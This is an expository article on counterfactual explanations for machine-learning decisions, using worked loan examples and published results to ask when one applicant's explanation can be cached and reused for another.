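# Counterfactual explanations and when two of them are similar enough to be treated as interchangeable

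## What a counterfactual explanation is and when someone would want to reuse one

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different about a case for a machine-learning model to decide it the other way. The usual example is a refused loan. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant can use this explanation without understanding the model, which may have millions of internal variables, and that was a large part of the appeal. Wachter and colleagues wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, find grounds to contest it, and work out what to change before applying again.

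Someone who provides counterfactual explanations may want to know whether one can replace another, for example when a second applicant is almost the same as the first, or when a colleague's software produces a different explanation for the same applicant. Two counterfactuals are interchangeable when, for a stated purpose and within a stated tolerance, replacing one with the other makes no difference that matters. Researchers have not agreed on a criterion for this. Any criterion has to include the purpose, because two counterfactuals can be equally good as advice even if one is much weaker as grounds for a complaint.

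### Input, endpoint and change

A made-up bank scores applicants by adding their income to twice their savings, both in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who reaches 100. The scoring rule is the model, a function f from a list of features to a number, and 100 is the decision threshold, t. Ana has an income of 50 and savings of 10, so she scores 70 and the bank refuses her. The bank also refuses Ben, who has an income of 48 and savings of 10 and scores 68.

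The case to be explained is the input x, which for Ana is (50, 10). A counterfactual for her has an endpoint c, an altered version of her case that the model approves, and a change, c − x, which she can read as an instruction about what to alter. Papers differ on which of the two they call the counterfactual. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a second data point near the first, while *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reserves "counterfactual explanation" for the change. The distinction matters little while the explanation is used only for Ana, since anyone who knows her input can calculate either one from the other, but it matters when the explanation is reused for Ben.

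### Finding the closest one

Any number of endpoints would get Ana approved, including one with an income of ten million dollars. Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest alteration that does the job, the "closest possible world" in the phrase they take from philosophy. An explainer, meaning the procedure that produces the explanations, can search for it by solving

min over c, max over λ: λ · (f(c) − y′)² + d(x, c)

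Here y′ is the score the applicant needs, d is a distance function, and λ is the weight on missing the target. The explainer solves for c with a modest λ, then raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to y′. The search can get stuck in a local optimum, so Wachter and colleagues ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result.

That is the penalty form. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, set it beside a constrained form, in which reaching the desired decision is a condition and only the distance is left to minimise. For the bank this comes to

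minimise d(x, c) subject to f(c) ≥ t

The paper's own version treats the change as the unknown. Applying a change means adding to the value of a numerical feature and replacing the value of a categorical one, because categories such as "temporary" and "permanent" can't be added together.

With Euclidean (straight-line) distance, we can solve Ana's case by hand. The approval boundary is the line income + 2 × savings = 100. The shortest path to it is perpendicular, which here means adding two dollars of savings for every dollar of income. Each step of 1 in income and 2 in savings adds 5 points. Ana is 30 points short, so she needs six steps, a change of (6, 12) that takes her to (56, 22). Ben is 32 points short, so he needs 6.4 steps, a change of (6.4, 12.8) that takes him to (54.4, 22.8). The distances are 13.4 for Ana and 14.3 for Ben.

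The penalty form reaches the same point only in the limit as λ grows. With squared Euclidean distance for d and a target of exactly 100, setting λ to 1 moves Ana by (5, 10), which scores 95 and is still refused. At λ = 10 she reaches about 99.4, and at λ = 100 about 99.94. For any finite λ the search stops slightly below the target, because accepting a slightly lower score always shortens the move. An implementer can get round this by aiming a bit above the threshold, but being close to the target and being approved are separate conditions, so someone has to check that the result is approved.

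### What people ask of a counterfactual

Checking it means checking validity, which is whether the model gives the desired decision at the endpoint. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 explainers on 18 datasets and, for classification tasks, measured validity as the share of generated counterfactuals that reach the target class.

Cost is the distance from input to endpoint under a stated distance measure, and the measure does a lot of work. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute differences feature by feature (Manhattan distance), after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely it typically varies:

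d(x, c) = Σₖ |xₖ − cₖ| / MADₖ

A sum of absolute differences tends to favour counterfactuals that leave most features unchanged. Suppose income and savings vary equally widely at Ana's bank. The closest counterfactual is then $15,000 more in savings and no change in income, because a dollar of savings adds twice as many points as a dollar of income. Ana would therefore get a different letter depending on which of two reasonable distance measures the bank used.

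Plausibility is how closely the endpoint resembles cases that occur in the data. In an early experiment, Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, then searched for changes to these inputs that would bring each prediction to the average. With unscaled squared distance, and race restricted to its two recorded values, the search produced implausible endpoints, changing one student's grade-point average from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4. Dividing each squared difference by a measure of the feature's spread brought the grade-point averages back into the ordinary range. Furman and colleagues measure plausibility more directly, with a separate model that estimates how probable the endpoint is given the data.

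Actionability is whether the recipient can make the change. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that some features are fixed, like ethnicity, and others can move in only one direction, like age. The law-school experiment fails here too, because for every black student in the published examples, the repaired search produced a counterfactual that changed the student's race to white. This is useless as advice but rather good evidence that the model's predictions depend on race, and Wachter and colleagues say that counterfactuals can serve as such evidence.

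Even a counterfactual that meets all four demands describes the model, which may not match what would happen in the world. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, discuss an applicant who is told that they would have got a loan with £5,000 more salary and two pets. That can be true of the function the bank uses, but the function doesn't represent what else changes in a person's life when they earn more or get pets. Tull and colleagues argue that such an explanation is therefore not a counterfactual in the causal modelling sense.

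### Feature attributions

Counterfactuals have a better-known rival. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to the prediction, relative to some baseline. The most familiar version is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced as one member of a class of additive methods that also includes LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around the input. In SHAP the numbers add up to the score:

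f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_d

The base value φ₀ is the average prediction, and φⱼ is the part of the difference from that average attributed to feature j. For a linear model with independent features, φⱼ is the feature's weight times its distance from the population mean, wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]). Lundberg and Lee's corollary for linear models instead gives φ₀ as the model's constant term. For Ana's bank that term is 0, but the φ values add up to the model's prediction only if φ₀ is the average score.

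Suppose the average applicant has an income of 60 and savings of 20, which gives an average score of 100. Ana's income contributes 1 × (50 − 60) = −10 and her savings contribute 2 × (10 − 20) = −20, so her score is 100 − 10 − 20 = 70.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Input (income, savings) | (50, 10) | (48, 10) |
| Score | 70 | 68 |
| Closest change | (6, 12) | (6.4, 12.8) |
| Endpoint | (56, 22) | (54.4, 22.8) |
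| Attributions | (−10, −20) | (−12, −20) |

Ana and Ben have the same savings and the same attribution for savings, but Ben's counterfactual has $800 more in savings than Ana's. This is because he has a larger gap to close and the Euclidean rule spreads it over both features.

The attributions here add up to each applicant's shortfall only because the average applicant is exactly on the threshold. In general, an attribution compares an applicant with a baseline, while a counterfactual compares them with the closest version of their application that would be approved. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists several common baselines, including the population mean and a case with every feature set to zero. With the zero baseline, the same model and application would give Ana attributions of +50 and +20.

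Counterfactual explanations and feature attributions can also disagree about which features matter. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) generated counterfactuals while restricting which features could change. On two standard datasets, one about income and one about credit, they found more counterfactuals by changing features outside the top three in the LIME or SHAP ranking than by changing any of the top three. A high attribution is therefore a poor guide to what a person would have to change.

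### Where the question of interchangeability comes up

Ana and Ben are the simplest case, because their inputs are similar and the bank has already worked out an explanation for one of them. Günther and colleagues think an applicant who gets a counterfactual might well assume, on their own, that people with a similar background would get the loan by making a similar change. They propose a card that shows how far this assumption holds. In their example, from a model trained on German credit data, the card's advice is to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. The card also lists who else would get the same advice, namely applicants younger than 26.5 who have no checking account and less than 100 marks saved.

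Providers can also save computing time by reusing explanations. In the benchmark by Furman and colleagues, explainers that work on one input at a time took from under a second to more than 470 seconds. In a review of the theory, Artelt and colleagues report that finding the counterfactual that requires the least change is computationally hard for ensembles of models and for most single models, with decision trees among the exceptions. Most of these results assume features that take only discrete values, so they don't automatically apply to features such as income and savings. To avoid repeating these computations, a provider might keep an explanation cache, a store of past explanations used to answer new requests.

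The question also comes up with a single applicant and two explainers. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows that ten counterfactual algorithms gave widely varying explanations for one person in an Australian credit dataset. Even one algorithm can give different explanations from different random starting points. Hinns and colleagues show why this matters with a story about Alice, whom Bob has refused a loan. He tells her that €10,000 more income and two more years of work would have been enough. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and gets the loan. Bob had also found a second counterfactual but didn't tell her that she would have got the loan if she had been a man. The explanation she received served her well if she only wanted the loan, but it was no substitute for the second one if she wanted to contest the refusal.

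Two years is also long enough for a lender to retrain its model, after which the same input has one counterfactual from the old model and another from the new one. Ana's endpoint scores exactly 100, so a new model that scores it even one point lower would change her approval back to a refusal. Artelt and colleagues describe a stricter version of the constrained problem, in which the endpoint must get the desired decision from every model in a set of plausible successors. The hard part is presumably knowing which models belong in that set.

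Finally, a provider may want one explanation for a whole group, because a single rule is easier to publish and audit than a separate explanation for each person. Furman and colleagues include explainers that do this for a subgroup or for everyone the model rejects. One looks for a single fixed change that works for all members, while others give them a shared direction and let each person move as far along it as necessary.

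### What "similar" usually means

In this literature, "similarity" usually means how close a counterfactual is to the input, which is the same thing as cost. Sokol and colleagues use the word this way, and *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) treats it as a synonym for proximity. Interchangeability concerns the distance between two counterfactuals, which can be small when their distances from the inputs are large, or the reverse. Ana's two counterfactuals, (56, 22) and (50, 25), are at Euclidean distances of 13.4 and 15 from her input, so both count as fairly similar in the usual sense, but only one requires a raise. Ana's and Ben's endpoints are only 1.8 apart, although each is more than 13 from the person it is meant for.

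Comparisons between counterfactuals appear under other names. Sokol and colleagues use "stability" for the requirement that neighbouring inputs receive similar or identical counterfactuals. *CONFEX* (2025) measures "sensitivity" to small changes in the input by dividing the deviation between two counterfactuals by the cost of the first. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, describes pairwise distances among several counterfactuals for the same input as a measure of diversity. Large distances are desirable in that case because the purpose of offering several counterfactuals is to give the recipient a real choice.

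## Why counterfactuals are harder to reuse than feature attributions

*Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems* (Singh and Roy, 2026) describes a working cache for feature attributions. It is designed for small devices, such as factory sensors and the computers in cars, which can run a model but have little computing power left over to explain it. The attribution methods SHAP and LIME repeatedly alter the input and record how the model's output responds, which takes more than a thousand model calls per explanation. The system stores each finished explanation on a nearby server and returns it when a similar input comes in. Its design makes explicit the conditions that must hold for reuse to be safe.

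### How the attribution cache works

A request to the cache consists of an input, a model and the lowest fidelity the requester will accept. Fidelity measures how well an explanation reproduces the model. An attribution doubles as a simple stand-in for the model, a surrogate g, which predicts the output by adding up the features' contributions. Singh and Roy define fidelity as one minus the average gap between the two:

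fidelity = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)|

The lookup then runs as follows.

1. The cache converts the input into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar inputs get similar lists, and retrieves the stored explanations with the nearest embeddings.
2. It skips any explanation whose embedding is further away than a set threshold.
3. It skips any explanation whose stored prediction differs from the model's prediction for the new input.
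4. If an explanation comes from an older version of the model, the cache makes 15 slightly altered copies of the new input and compares the model's outputs on them with the surrogate's. It skips the explanation if they disagree too much.
5. It returns the first remaining explanation with high enough fidelity. If there is none, the system computes a new explanation and stores it.

An explanation can be reused under four conditions: the inputs are similar, the predictions match, the model version is current (or the old explanation passes the 15-copy test), and the explanation keeps its fidelity. As written, the fidelity condition concerns the new input, but the published algorithm looks up the fidelity figure stored with the explanation. It runs the 15-copy test only when the model has changed. Between model updates, the cache therefore relies on Singh and Roy's stated assumption that if x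 ≈ x′ and f(x) = f(x′), the explanations of x and x′ are approximately the same.

They tested the system in three deployments: quality control in manufacturing with 150 devices, a fleet of 80 autonomous vehicles, and vital-sign monitoring for 200 patients. The cache answered 72% of requests on average. The rate was lowest for the vehicles, at 68.5%, because driving scenes vary more than factory readings. The mean response time was 42 milliseconds, compared with 68 for a similar system with no cache. Mean fidelity was 0.923, compared with 0.945 for explanations computed fresh in the cloud. Reuse probably didn't cause that gap, since fidelity was 0.918 with the cache switched off. A likelier cause seems to be that the system also chooses among explanation methods according to what a device can handle. With the models updated every six hours, the 15-copy test caught 95.5% of outdated explanations,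 and fidelity dropped to 0.887 without the test.

This is decent evidence that reused attributions still describe the model well. It's weaker evidence that they match freshly computed ones, because none of the reported metrics compares the two directly, and two surrogates can fit a model about equally well while ranking the features differently.

Singh and Roy tested only feature attributions, partly because these have well-understood fidelity metrics. They left counterfactuals to future work because they considered them more specific to the input, and they identified choosing a suitable similarity measure as the open problem.

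### The four conditions applied to a counterfactual

Suppose a bank runs a cache like this one and has stored Ana's explanations. When Ben asks for his, the cache returns Ana's, because his input is close to hers, the bank has refused them both, and the model hasn't changed.

If it holds her attributions, Ben gets −10 for income and −20 for savings. Added to the base value of 100, these give 70, which is 2 points above his real score of 68. He still learns that both features lower his score and that savings lower it more.

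If it stores her counterfactual as a change, Ben is told that he needs $6,000 more income and $12,000 more savings. That would put him at (54, 22), which scores 98, and the bank would refuse him again. The error is still 2 points, but this time it reverses the outcome.

Ana's endpoint would have served Ben better. The model approves anyone at (56, 22), so Ben would be approved if he added 8 to his income and 12 to his savings. That is a distance of 14.4, barely more than the 14.3 to his own closest counterfactual. As long as the model doesn't change, a stored endpoint stays valid for every recipient who can reach it, though some have to move farther than others. A stored change may not work for a different recipient, and this distinction between endpoints and changes doesn't arise when caching attributions.

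*Shahin* (Hasani, Thirumuruganathan and colleagues, 2021) uses the same fact, that a model's output for a given input doesn't depend on who requests it, to speed up attributions without reusing finished explanations. The system finds combinations of feature values that many rows of a dataset share, generates altered copies that keep each combination, runs the model on them once and stores the outputs. When LIME or SHAP later explains a row with that combination, it uses the stored outputs instead of calling the model again. Model calls took up 88% of LIME's running time in one test. With batches of 50,000 rows, LIME ran about 20 times faster and SHAP about 18 times faster, and the SHAP explanations were identical to those computed one at a time. A search for counterfactuals could presumably use stored outputs in the same way, but Hasani and colleagues applied the idea only to LIME, SHAP and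 Anchor, a method that explains a decision with an if-then rule.

The fidelity condition has no direct equivalent for counterfactuals. A surrogate makes a prediction at every point near the input, so the cache can compare it with the model at 15 points and average the errors. A counterfactual makes only one prediction, that the model will approve the endpoint. Testing this takes one model call instead of 15, and the same call works when the bank has changed its model. But it tests only validity, not whether the endpoint is anywhere near the closest one for the new recipient.

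That second question can be much harder to answer. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, compare the two checks for models that consist of a logical formula over yes/no features. Checking that a proposed alteration flips the decision takes time proportional to the number of features, but checking that no closer alteration would flip it is co-NP-complete, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it. A cache can therefore quickly confirm that a stored counterfactual works, but in general it can't quickly confirm that a fresh search would have returned the same one.

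The remaining conditions are that the inputs are similar and that their predictions match. A cache can easily apply both to counterfactuals, but two inputs can meet them and still have completely different counterfactuals.

### Two similar inputs with opposite counterfactuals

Suppose a model with a single feature rejects values strictly between 0 and 10 and accepts all others. The nearest counterfactual for an input of 4.9 is 0, which is 4.9 away, while 10 is 5.1 away. For an input of 5.1, the nearest counterfactual is 10. Although the inputs differ by only 0.2, their counterfactuals are 10 apart, and one recipient is told to lower the value while the other is told to raise it.

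Attributions for the same model can change only slightly between nearby inputs. Suppose the model computes the score f(x) = (x − 5)² − 25, accepts when the score is at least 0, and has an average score of 0 across the population. Because there is only one feature, its SHAP value is the score minus the average. SmoothGrad, another attribution method, averages the model's gradient (the rate at which the score changes) over noisy copies of the input, which here gives 2(x − 5).

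| | Input 4.9 | Input 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | −24.99 | −24.99 |
| SHAP value | −24.99 | −24.99 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Nearest endpoint | 0 | 10 |
| Change | −4.9 | +4.9 |

A cache could swap the SHAP values of these two inputs without anyone noticing. If it swapped the changes, the recipient at 5.1 would move down by 4.9, arrive at 0.2 and be rejected again. If it swapped the endpoints, the same recipient would move 5.1 instead of 4.9 and be accepted. The jump therefore does less damage if the cache stores endpoints rather than changes, because it occurs where the two options are almost equally far away, and the distance between the inputs limits how much farther the recipient has to move.

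The two kinds of explanation differ because SmoothGrad samples the model close to the input, while the nearest counterfactual depends on where the decision boundary is, which can be far away. Someone who sees only this model's decisions could test 15 altered copies of 4.9 and 15 of 5.1, all within one unit of the original, and get 30 rejections. The decisions near the two inputs don't show that their counterfactuals point in opposite directions, so a local test like Singh and Roy's can't detect this.

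An ordinary model can produce this too. Suppose Ana's bank also approves anyone with an income of at least 65, whatever their savings. Ana is 15 away from that income and 13.4 away from the old boundary, so her closest endpoint is still (56, 22). Cleo has an income of 52 and savings of 9, which gives her the same score as Ana, 70. She is also 13.4 away from the old boundary but only 13 away from an income of 65, so her closest endpoint is (65, 9). Ana's explanation is a small raise and a lot more savings, while Cleo's is a large raise and no change in savings. Their inputs are 2.2 apart and their endpoints are 15.8 apart.

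But Ana's change also works for Cleo. It takes her to (58, 21), which scores exactly 100, at a distance of 13.4, compared with 13 for her closest counterfactual. A bank can give both applicants the same explanation if it tolerates an extra distance of half a unit, but not if it insists on giving each applicant the closest counterfactual.

*Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (Leofante and Potyka, 2023) generalises the example to any number of features. The model rejects every point within a distance r of a centre and accepts the points outside. From any rejected input other than the centre itself, the shortest way out is straight along the radius. If the centre is the origin, the shortest paths from an input x near the centre and from its mirror image −x end on opposite sides of the ball, 2r apart, however close the two inputs are.

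This is enough to defeat a fairly natural definition of robustness. Leofante and Potyka call an explainer (ε, k)-robust if, for any two inputs with the same decision that are less than ε apart, the distance between their counterfactuals is at most k times the distance between the inputs:

d(c₁, c₂) ≤ k · d(x₁, x₂)

(This form is for explainers that return one counterfactual. Leofante and Potyka propose returning several as a partial remedy, and the full definition covers that case too.) For any ε and k, there is an x close enough to the centre that x and −x violate the inequality. A better search algorithm doesn't help, because the explainer in the example already finds the exact optimum.

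The effect is milder further from the centre. A small sideways step from x moves the endpoint r/‖x‖ times as far, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. The endpoint moves twice as far for an input halfway to the boundary, and a hundred times as far for an input at a hundredth of the radius. So nearby inputs can have widely separated counterfactuals even without an exact tie. How far apart the two counterfactuals can be depends on where the inputs are in the rejected region, which a cache with one fixed similarity threshold doesn't account for.

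### The impossibility theorem

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that for some models no explainer, even one that doesn't have to return the closest endpoint, can avoid the jump if it gives useful advice to everyone who could act on it.

They consider any method φ that assigns to each input x a vector φ(x) with one number per feature. This includes both attributions and counterfactuals, because the change c − x is also such a vector. They then ask for two properties.

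The property of usefulness they call recourse sensitivity, recourse being a person's ability to get a different decision by altering their own features. Suppose a person can move a distance of at most δ from x, perhaps under further restrictions, such as altering no more than k features. Let T(x) be the set of points within reach that give the person what they want. The method is recourse sensitive if, for every x where T(x) isn't empty,

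φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0 and some y in T(x)

The vector has to point towards some success within reach. This requirement is lenient because the vector's length doesn't matter, any successful direction will do, and the method can output anything where no success is within reach.

The other property is continuity, meaning that φ(x) never jumps when x changes gradually. This is also lenient because it doesn't limit how fast φ(x) may change, whereas Leofante and Potyka cap the rate at k.

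The theorem covers any δ greater than 0 and any measure of success that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the move. For each such choice, there is a continuous model f for which no method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. The other conditions are mild. Success must be possible but not automatic, and the feature space must contain a line segment longer than δ along which the person is free to move.

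Fokkema and colleagues sketch the proof using the function x², and the same argument works for the model that rejects values between 0 and 10. Suppose people can change their value by up to 6.

- Someone at 3 can reach 0 but can't reach 10, so φ(3) has to be negative.
- Someone at 7 can reach 10 but can't reach 0, so φ(7) has to be positive.
- If φ is continuous, it must pass through zero somewhere between 3 and 7.
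- Everyone between 3 and 7 can reach at least one of the two exits, and a vector of zero doesn't point towards either of them, so recourse sensitivity forbids it.

The full proof constructs a function with a flat stretch of low values, narrow enough that someone in the middle can reach the high values on either side. It then places this function along a line in a space with more features.

The contradiction depends on the reach δ. If people could move only by 4, nobody between 4 and 6 could get accepted, so the method's output could pass through zero there and the contradiction would disappear. An explainer that always reports the closest endpoint would still jump at 5, but a continuous alternative would exist. The conflict affects people who can reach either endpoint.

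A counterfactual explainer that minimises distance is always recourse sensitive, because the closest endpoint is within reach whenever any endpoint is. When the theorem applies, it therefore can't be continuous. SmoothGrad is always continuous, so in those cases it isn't recourse sensitive. In the example, its value at 5 is exactly zero, which suggests that the feature makes no difference, even though someone there could get accepted by moving it in either direction. Fokkema and colleagues think that recourse should take priority if the aim is to help people change decisions, which seems right. But neighbouring people will then sometimes get unrelated explanations, which makes a cache hard to build.

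### Models that escape the theorem

The theorem shows that some models are troublesome, but many are not. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the closest counterfactual under Euclidean distance is unique and varies continuously with the input if the model is continuous, people can move without restriction, and the set of accepted points is convex (the straight line between any two accepted points stays in the set).

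Ana's original bank is such a case, because everything on one side of a straight line is a convex set. A standard result about projections onto convex sets gives a stronger guarantee for these models, that the closest endpoints for two inputs are never further apart than the inputs themselves. Ana and Ben are 2 apart, and their endpoints are 1.8 apart. A cache for such a bank could use input similarity fairly reliably, at least if it stored endpoints.

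However, the approved region can easily stop being convex. The bank's second route to approval has this effect, because the straight line from an applicant with high savings to one with a high income can cross the refused region. Fokkema and colleagues expect the problem in most non-trivial models used in practice, including linear models with an added quadratic feature, decision trees and neural networks.

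For a person who can alter only one feature, they identify exactly which models allow a method with both properties. In one dimension, such a method exists exactly when everyone with a success in reach can be assigned to "move down", "move up" or "stay" so that at least one point always separates the "down" group from the "up" group (with a similar condition on those who stay). In the interval example with a reach of 6, the "down" and "up" groups touch somewhere under every assignment, so no method has both properties.

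Ties can matter even though inputs rarely fall exactly on one. In the unrestricted two-class case, the inputs with more than one closest endpoint form a set of measure zero, so an input drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never be a tie. But Fokkema and colleagues point out that around each tie where the explanation jumps, there is a neighbourhood of people who have a near-twin with a very different explanation. In the interval example, only the value 5 is a tie, but everyone between 4.9 and 5.1 is within 0.2 of somebody with the opposite instruction. In extreme cases, every possible input is close to a tie. The theorem doesn't establish how many actual applicants are close to one. That depends on the model and the population, so a provider would have to measure it.

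### Why a cache can't go by the decision alone

Amgoud and Cooper show why a provider can't, in general, ignore input similarity and keep one counterfactual per decision, so that everyone the bank refuses gets the same letter. They treat an explainer as a function that takes a model and an input and returns a set of explanations, each a list of feature values. They then define properties, or axioms, that one might want an explainer to have, four of which matter here.

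- Success: the explainer always returns at least one explanation.
- Non-Triviality: it never returns an empty explanation.
- Novelty: an explanation contains only feature values that the input doesn't already have.
- Equivalence: any two inputs to which the model gives the same decision receive the same explanations.

No explainer satisfies Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty for every model. The proof needs only two yes/no features and a model that outputs 1 when they are equal and 0 when they differ. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) get the same decision, so by Equivalence they must share their explanations. By Novelty, an explanation for (0, 0) can contain only 1s, and an explanation for (1, 1) can contain only 0s. A shared explanation therefore can't contain either value, so it must be empty, which violates Non-Triviality. Returning no explanation would violate Success.

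The same conflict arises if explanations list the values a person should change instead of the ones to adopt. Each explanation must then be part of the input, a property Amgoud and Cooper call Feasibility, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) have no part in common.

An explainer that returns the closest endpoint satisfies Success, Non-Triviality and Novelty, so it must violate Equivalence. Amgoud and Cooper sort counterfactuals into five types and class all such distance-based explainers as local, meaning each explanation is tied to an individual input.

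The two inputs in the proof have no feature value in common, so the result doesn't prevent similar inputs from sharing an explanation. It also doesn't hold for every individual model. In Amgoud and Cooper's running example, a model decides where to take a friend. The model picks the beach whenever the weather is hot, and otherwise the mountains or the cinema, depending on the temperature and the friend's favourite activity. It picks the cinema in four situations, and "if it had been hot" is a correct and novel counterfactual for all four.

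An explainer can also satisfy Equivalence by giving up Novelty. It could return every combination of feature values that guarantees a different decision, whether or not the recipient already has some of those values. This list is the same for everyone with the same decision, so a cache could store it once. But each recipient then has to work out which combinations include values they don't already have.

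Novelty requires a cache to make a check that attributions don't need. The advice to open a savings account is useless to someone who already has one, even if that person is otherwise almost identical to the applicant the explainer produced it for. An embedding that combines dozens of features into one distance can easily hide such a difference, so the cache would have to compare the stored feature values with the new recipient's before returning anything.

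### Attributions can be unstable too

It would be unfair to suggest that attributions are stable and counterfactuals aren't. The impossibility theorem covers both, and there is direct evidence against SHAP. Günther and colleagues, in their paper on explanation cards, call the SHAP values of an input x₀ locally stable if, within some region around x₀, the value φⱼ of each feature stays within a tolerance εⱼ of what it is at x₀. Because SHAP values add up to the score, it follows that

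|f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ ε₁ + … + ε_d

for every x in the region. So SHAP values can be stable only where the model itself is stable, and if the score changes abruptly, at least one SHAP value has to change with it. The inference runs in one direction only, since two SHAP values could move by large amounts and cancel each other out while the score stays put.

In an example with a model that predicts heart disease, Günther and colleagues plot the SHAP value of age for one patient and the patient's 50 nearest neighbours. Some values are positive and some negative, even among neighbours of almost the same age. Reusing the first patient's cached explanation for one of these neighbours could therefore give the wrong sign for age.

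Counterfactuals and feature attributions also have similar limits on how much they reveal about a model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already reveals. Counterfactuals are uninformative if all one knows about the model is that it's differentiable, and SHAP values are uninformative if all one knows is that it's a decision tree. Both become informative once the model's complexity is suitably limited, such as by a cap on how fast the score can change (for counterfactuals) or on the depth of the tree (for SHAP). Anyone generalising from one person's explanation to another's needs some assurance of such a limit, whichever kind of explanation they use.

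One difference that still matters for reuse is how the explanations fail. Fokkema and colleagues built a small model that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and a fourth attribution method all produced maps with the same value for every pixel. Darkening the background would have got the picture accepted, but following any of the maps would have left the contrast unchanged. This is a serious failure, but reuse hardly makes it worse, because a fresh attribution would have been just as useless. With counterfactuals, the reuse itself causes the loss, because it may replace a good fresh explanation with a bad one.

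Another difference is that a cache can catch a bad attribution on the spot. If the model behaves erratically near the new input, the stored surrogate will fit it poorly, and a handful of altered copies will usually reveal this. If the surrogate fits well, it does its job for the new input even if a fresh computation would have returned somewhat different numbers. (The published lookup would have to run its 15-copy test on every request to get this benefit.)

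The last difference is that the closest counterfactual leaves no margin for error. Günther and colleagues define a kind of stability for counterfactuals as well. A change v = c − x is stable around the input if there is a box around x, extending at least a little way in every direction, such that the model refuses every input x′ in the box and approves x′ + v:

f(x′) < t ≤ f(x′ + v)

The change v from x to the closest endpoint c can never meet this definition, for any model. Take a neighbour of x on the line through x and c, a tiny step further from c. Adding v to this neighbour gives a point just short of c. That point is closer to x than c is, so the model must refuse it, because c is the closest point it approves. Every box around x, however small, therefore contains someone for whom the change fails. Ben is such a neighbour for Ana, although he isn't exactly on the line.

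A provider who wants to reuse changes therefore has to ask the first applicant for a larger change than she needs. If the bank asked Ana to raise her income by 7 and her savings by 14, instead of 6 and 12, she would end up at (57, 24) with a score of 105, and the distance would be 15.7 instead of 13.4. The same change would raise Ben's score to 103, and it would work for every applicant whose current score is at least 65.

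## Choosing what two counterfactuals must have in common

The larger change of (7, 14) gets both Ana and Ben approved, so the bank could send them the same letter. If the bank instead sends each their own closest counterfactual, it's less obvious whether the two letters give the same explanation. The endpoints, (56, 22) and (54.4, 22.8), are different, and the changes differ in size, but they are parallel and both involve income and savings. Anyone comparing the letters has to decide which of these properties must match, and a choice that suits an applicant who wants advice may not suit an auditor.

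### Five possible requirements

Let x₁ and x₂ be two inputs, and c₁ and c₂ their endpoints.

| What must match | Condition | Do Ana and Ben match? |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | c₁ = c₂ | No |
| Change | c₁ − x₁ = c₂ − x₂ | No |
| Direction of change | c₂ − x₂ = α(c₁ − x₁) for some α > 0 | Yes |
| Changed features | c₁ differs from x₁ on the same features as c₂ from x₂ | Yes |
| Rule or region | c₁ and c₂ both satisfy one rule that guarantees approval | Depends on the rule |

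The table runs roughly from strict to lenient. Two counterfactuals with the same change also have the same direction, and two with the same direction also have the same changed features. The endpoint fits into this chain only when the inputs are identical, in which case the same endpoint means the same change. For example, Dora, who has an income of 56 and savings of 10, could reach Ana's endpoint by changing only her savings.

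An endpoint suits someone who wants a target, but a good target for one person may be a bad one for another. Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, describe a bank that tells an applicant earning €50,000 that she would have got the loan with €100,000. They compare her, a retiree on a fixed income, with someone on the same salary at the start of a promising career. Even if the endpoint is valid for both, only the person with the promising career has much chance of reaching it.

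Requiring identical endpoints also rejects explanations that are equally good. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) tried to list every endpoint that changes the decision by altering as few features as possible, for 3,755 predictions by tree-based models. They treated values as equal if no split in the trees separates them. The search finished within five minutes for 3,327 predictions, with a median of 19 tied endpoints and a maximum of 17,697. Two explainers could therefore give the same person different counterfactuals that are equally close. Ties are common here because counting features ignores how far each one moves, and they would be much rarer with Euclidean distance.

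A provider who wants to ask the same of everyone might require two counterfactuals to recommend the same change. But the same change can be harder for one person than for another. An applicant with an income of 10 and savings of 30 scores 70, just like Ana, and has the same closest change, (6, 12). The extra $6,000 of income is a 12% raise for Ana and a 60% raise for the other applicant. Requiring the same change can also be too strict, especially for auditing. In the version where the bank also approves any income of at least 65, Ana could be approved by earning $15,000 more, and Ben by earning $17,000 more. The changes differ, but an auditor would learn from either counterfactual that an income of 65 is enough.

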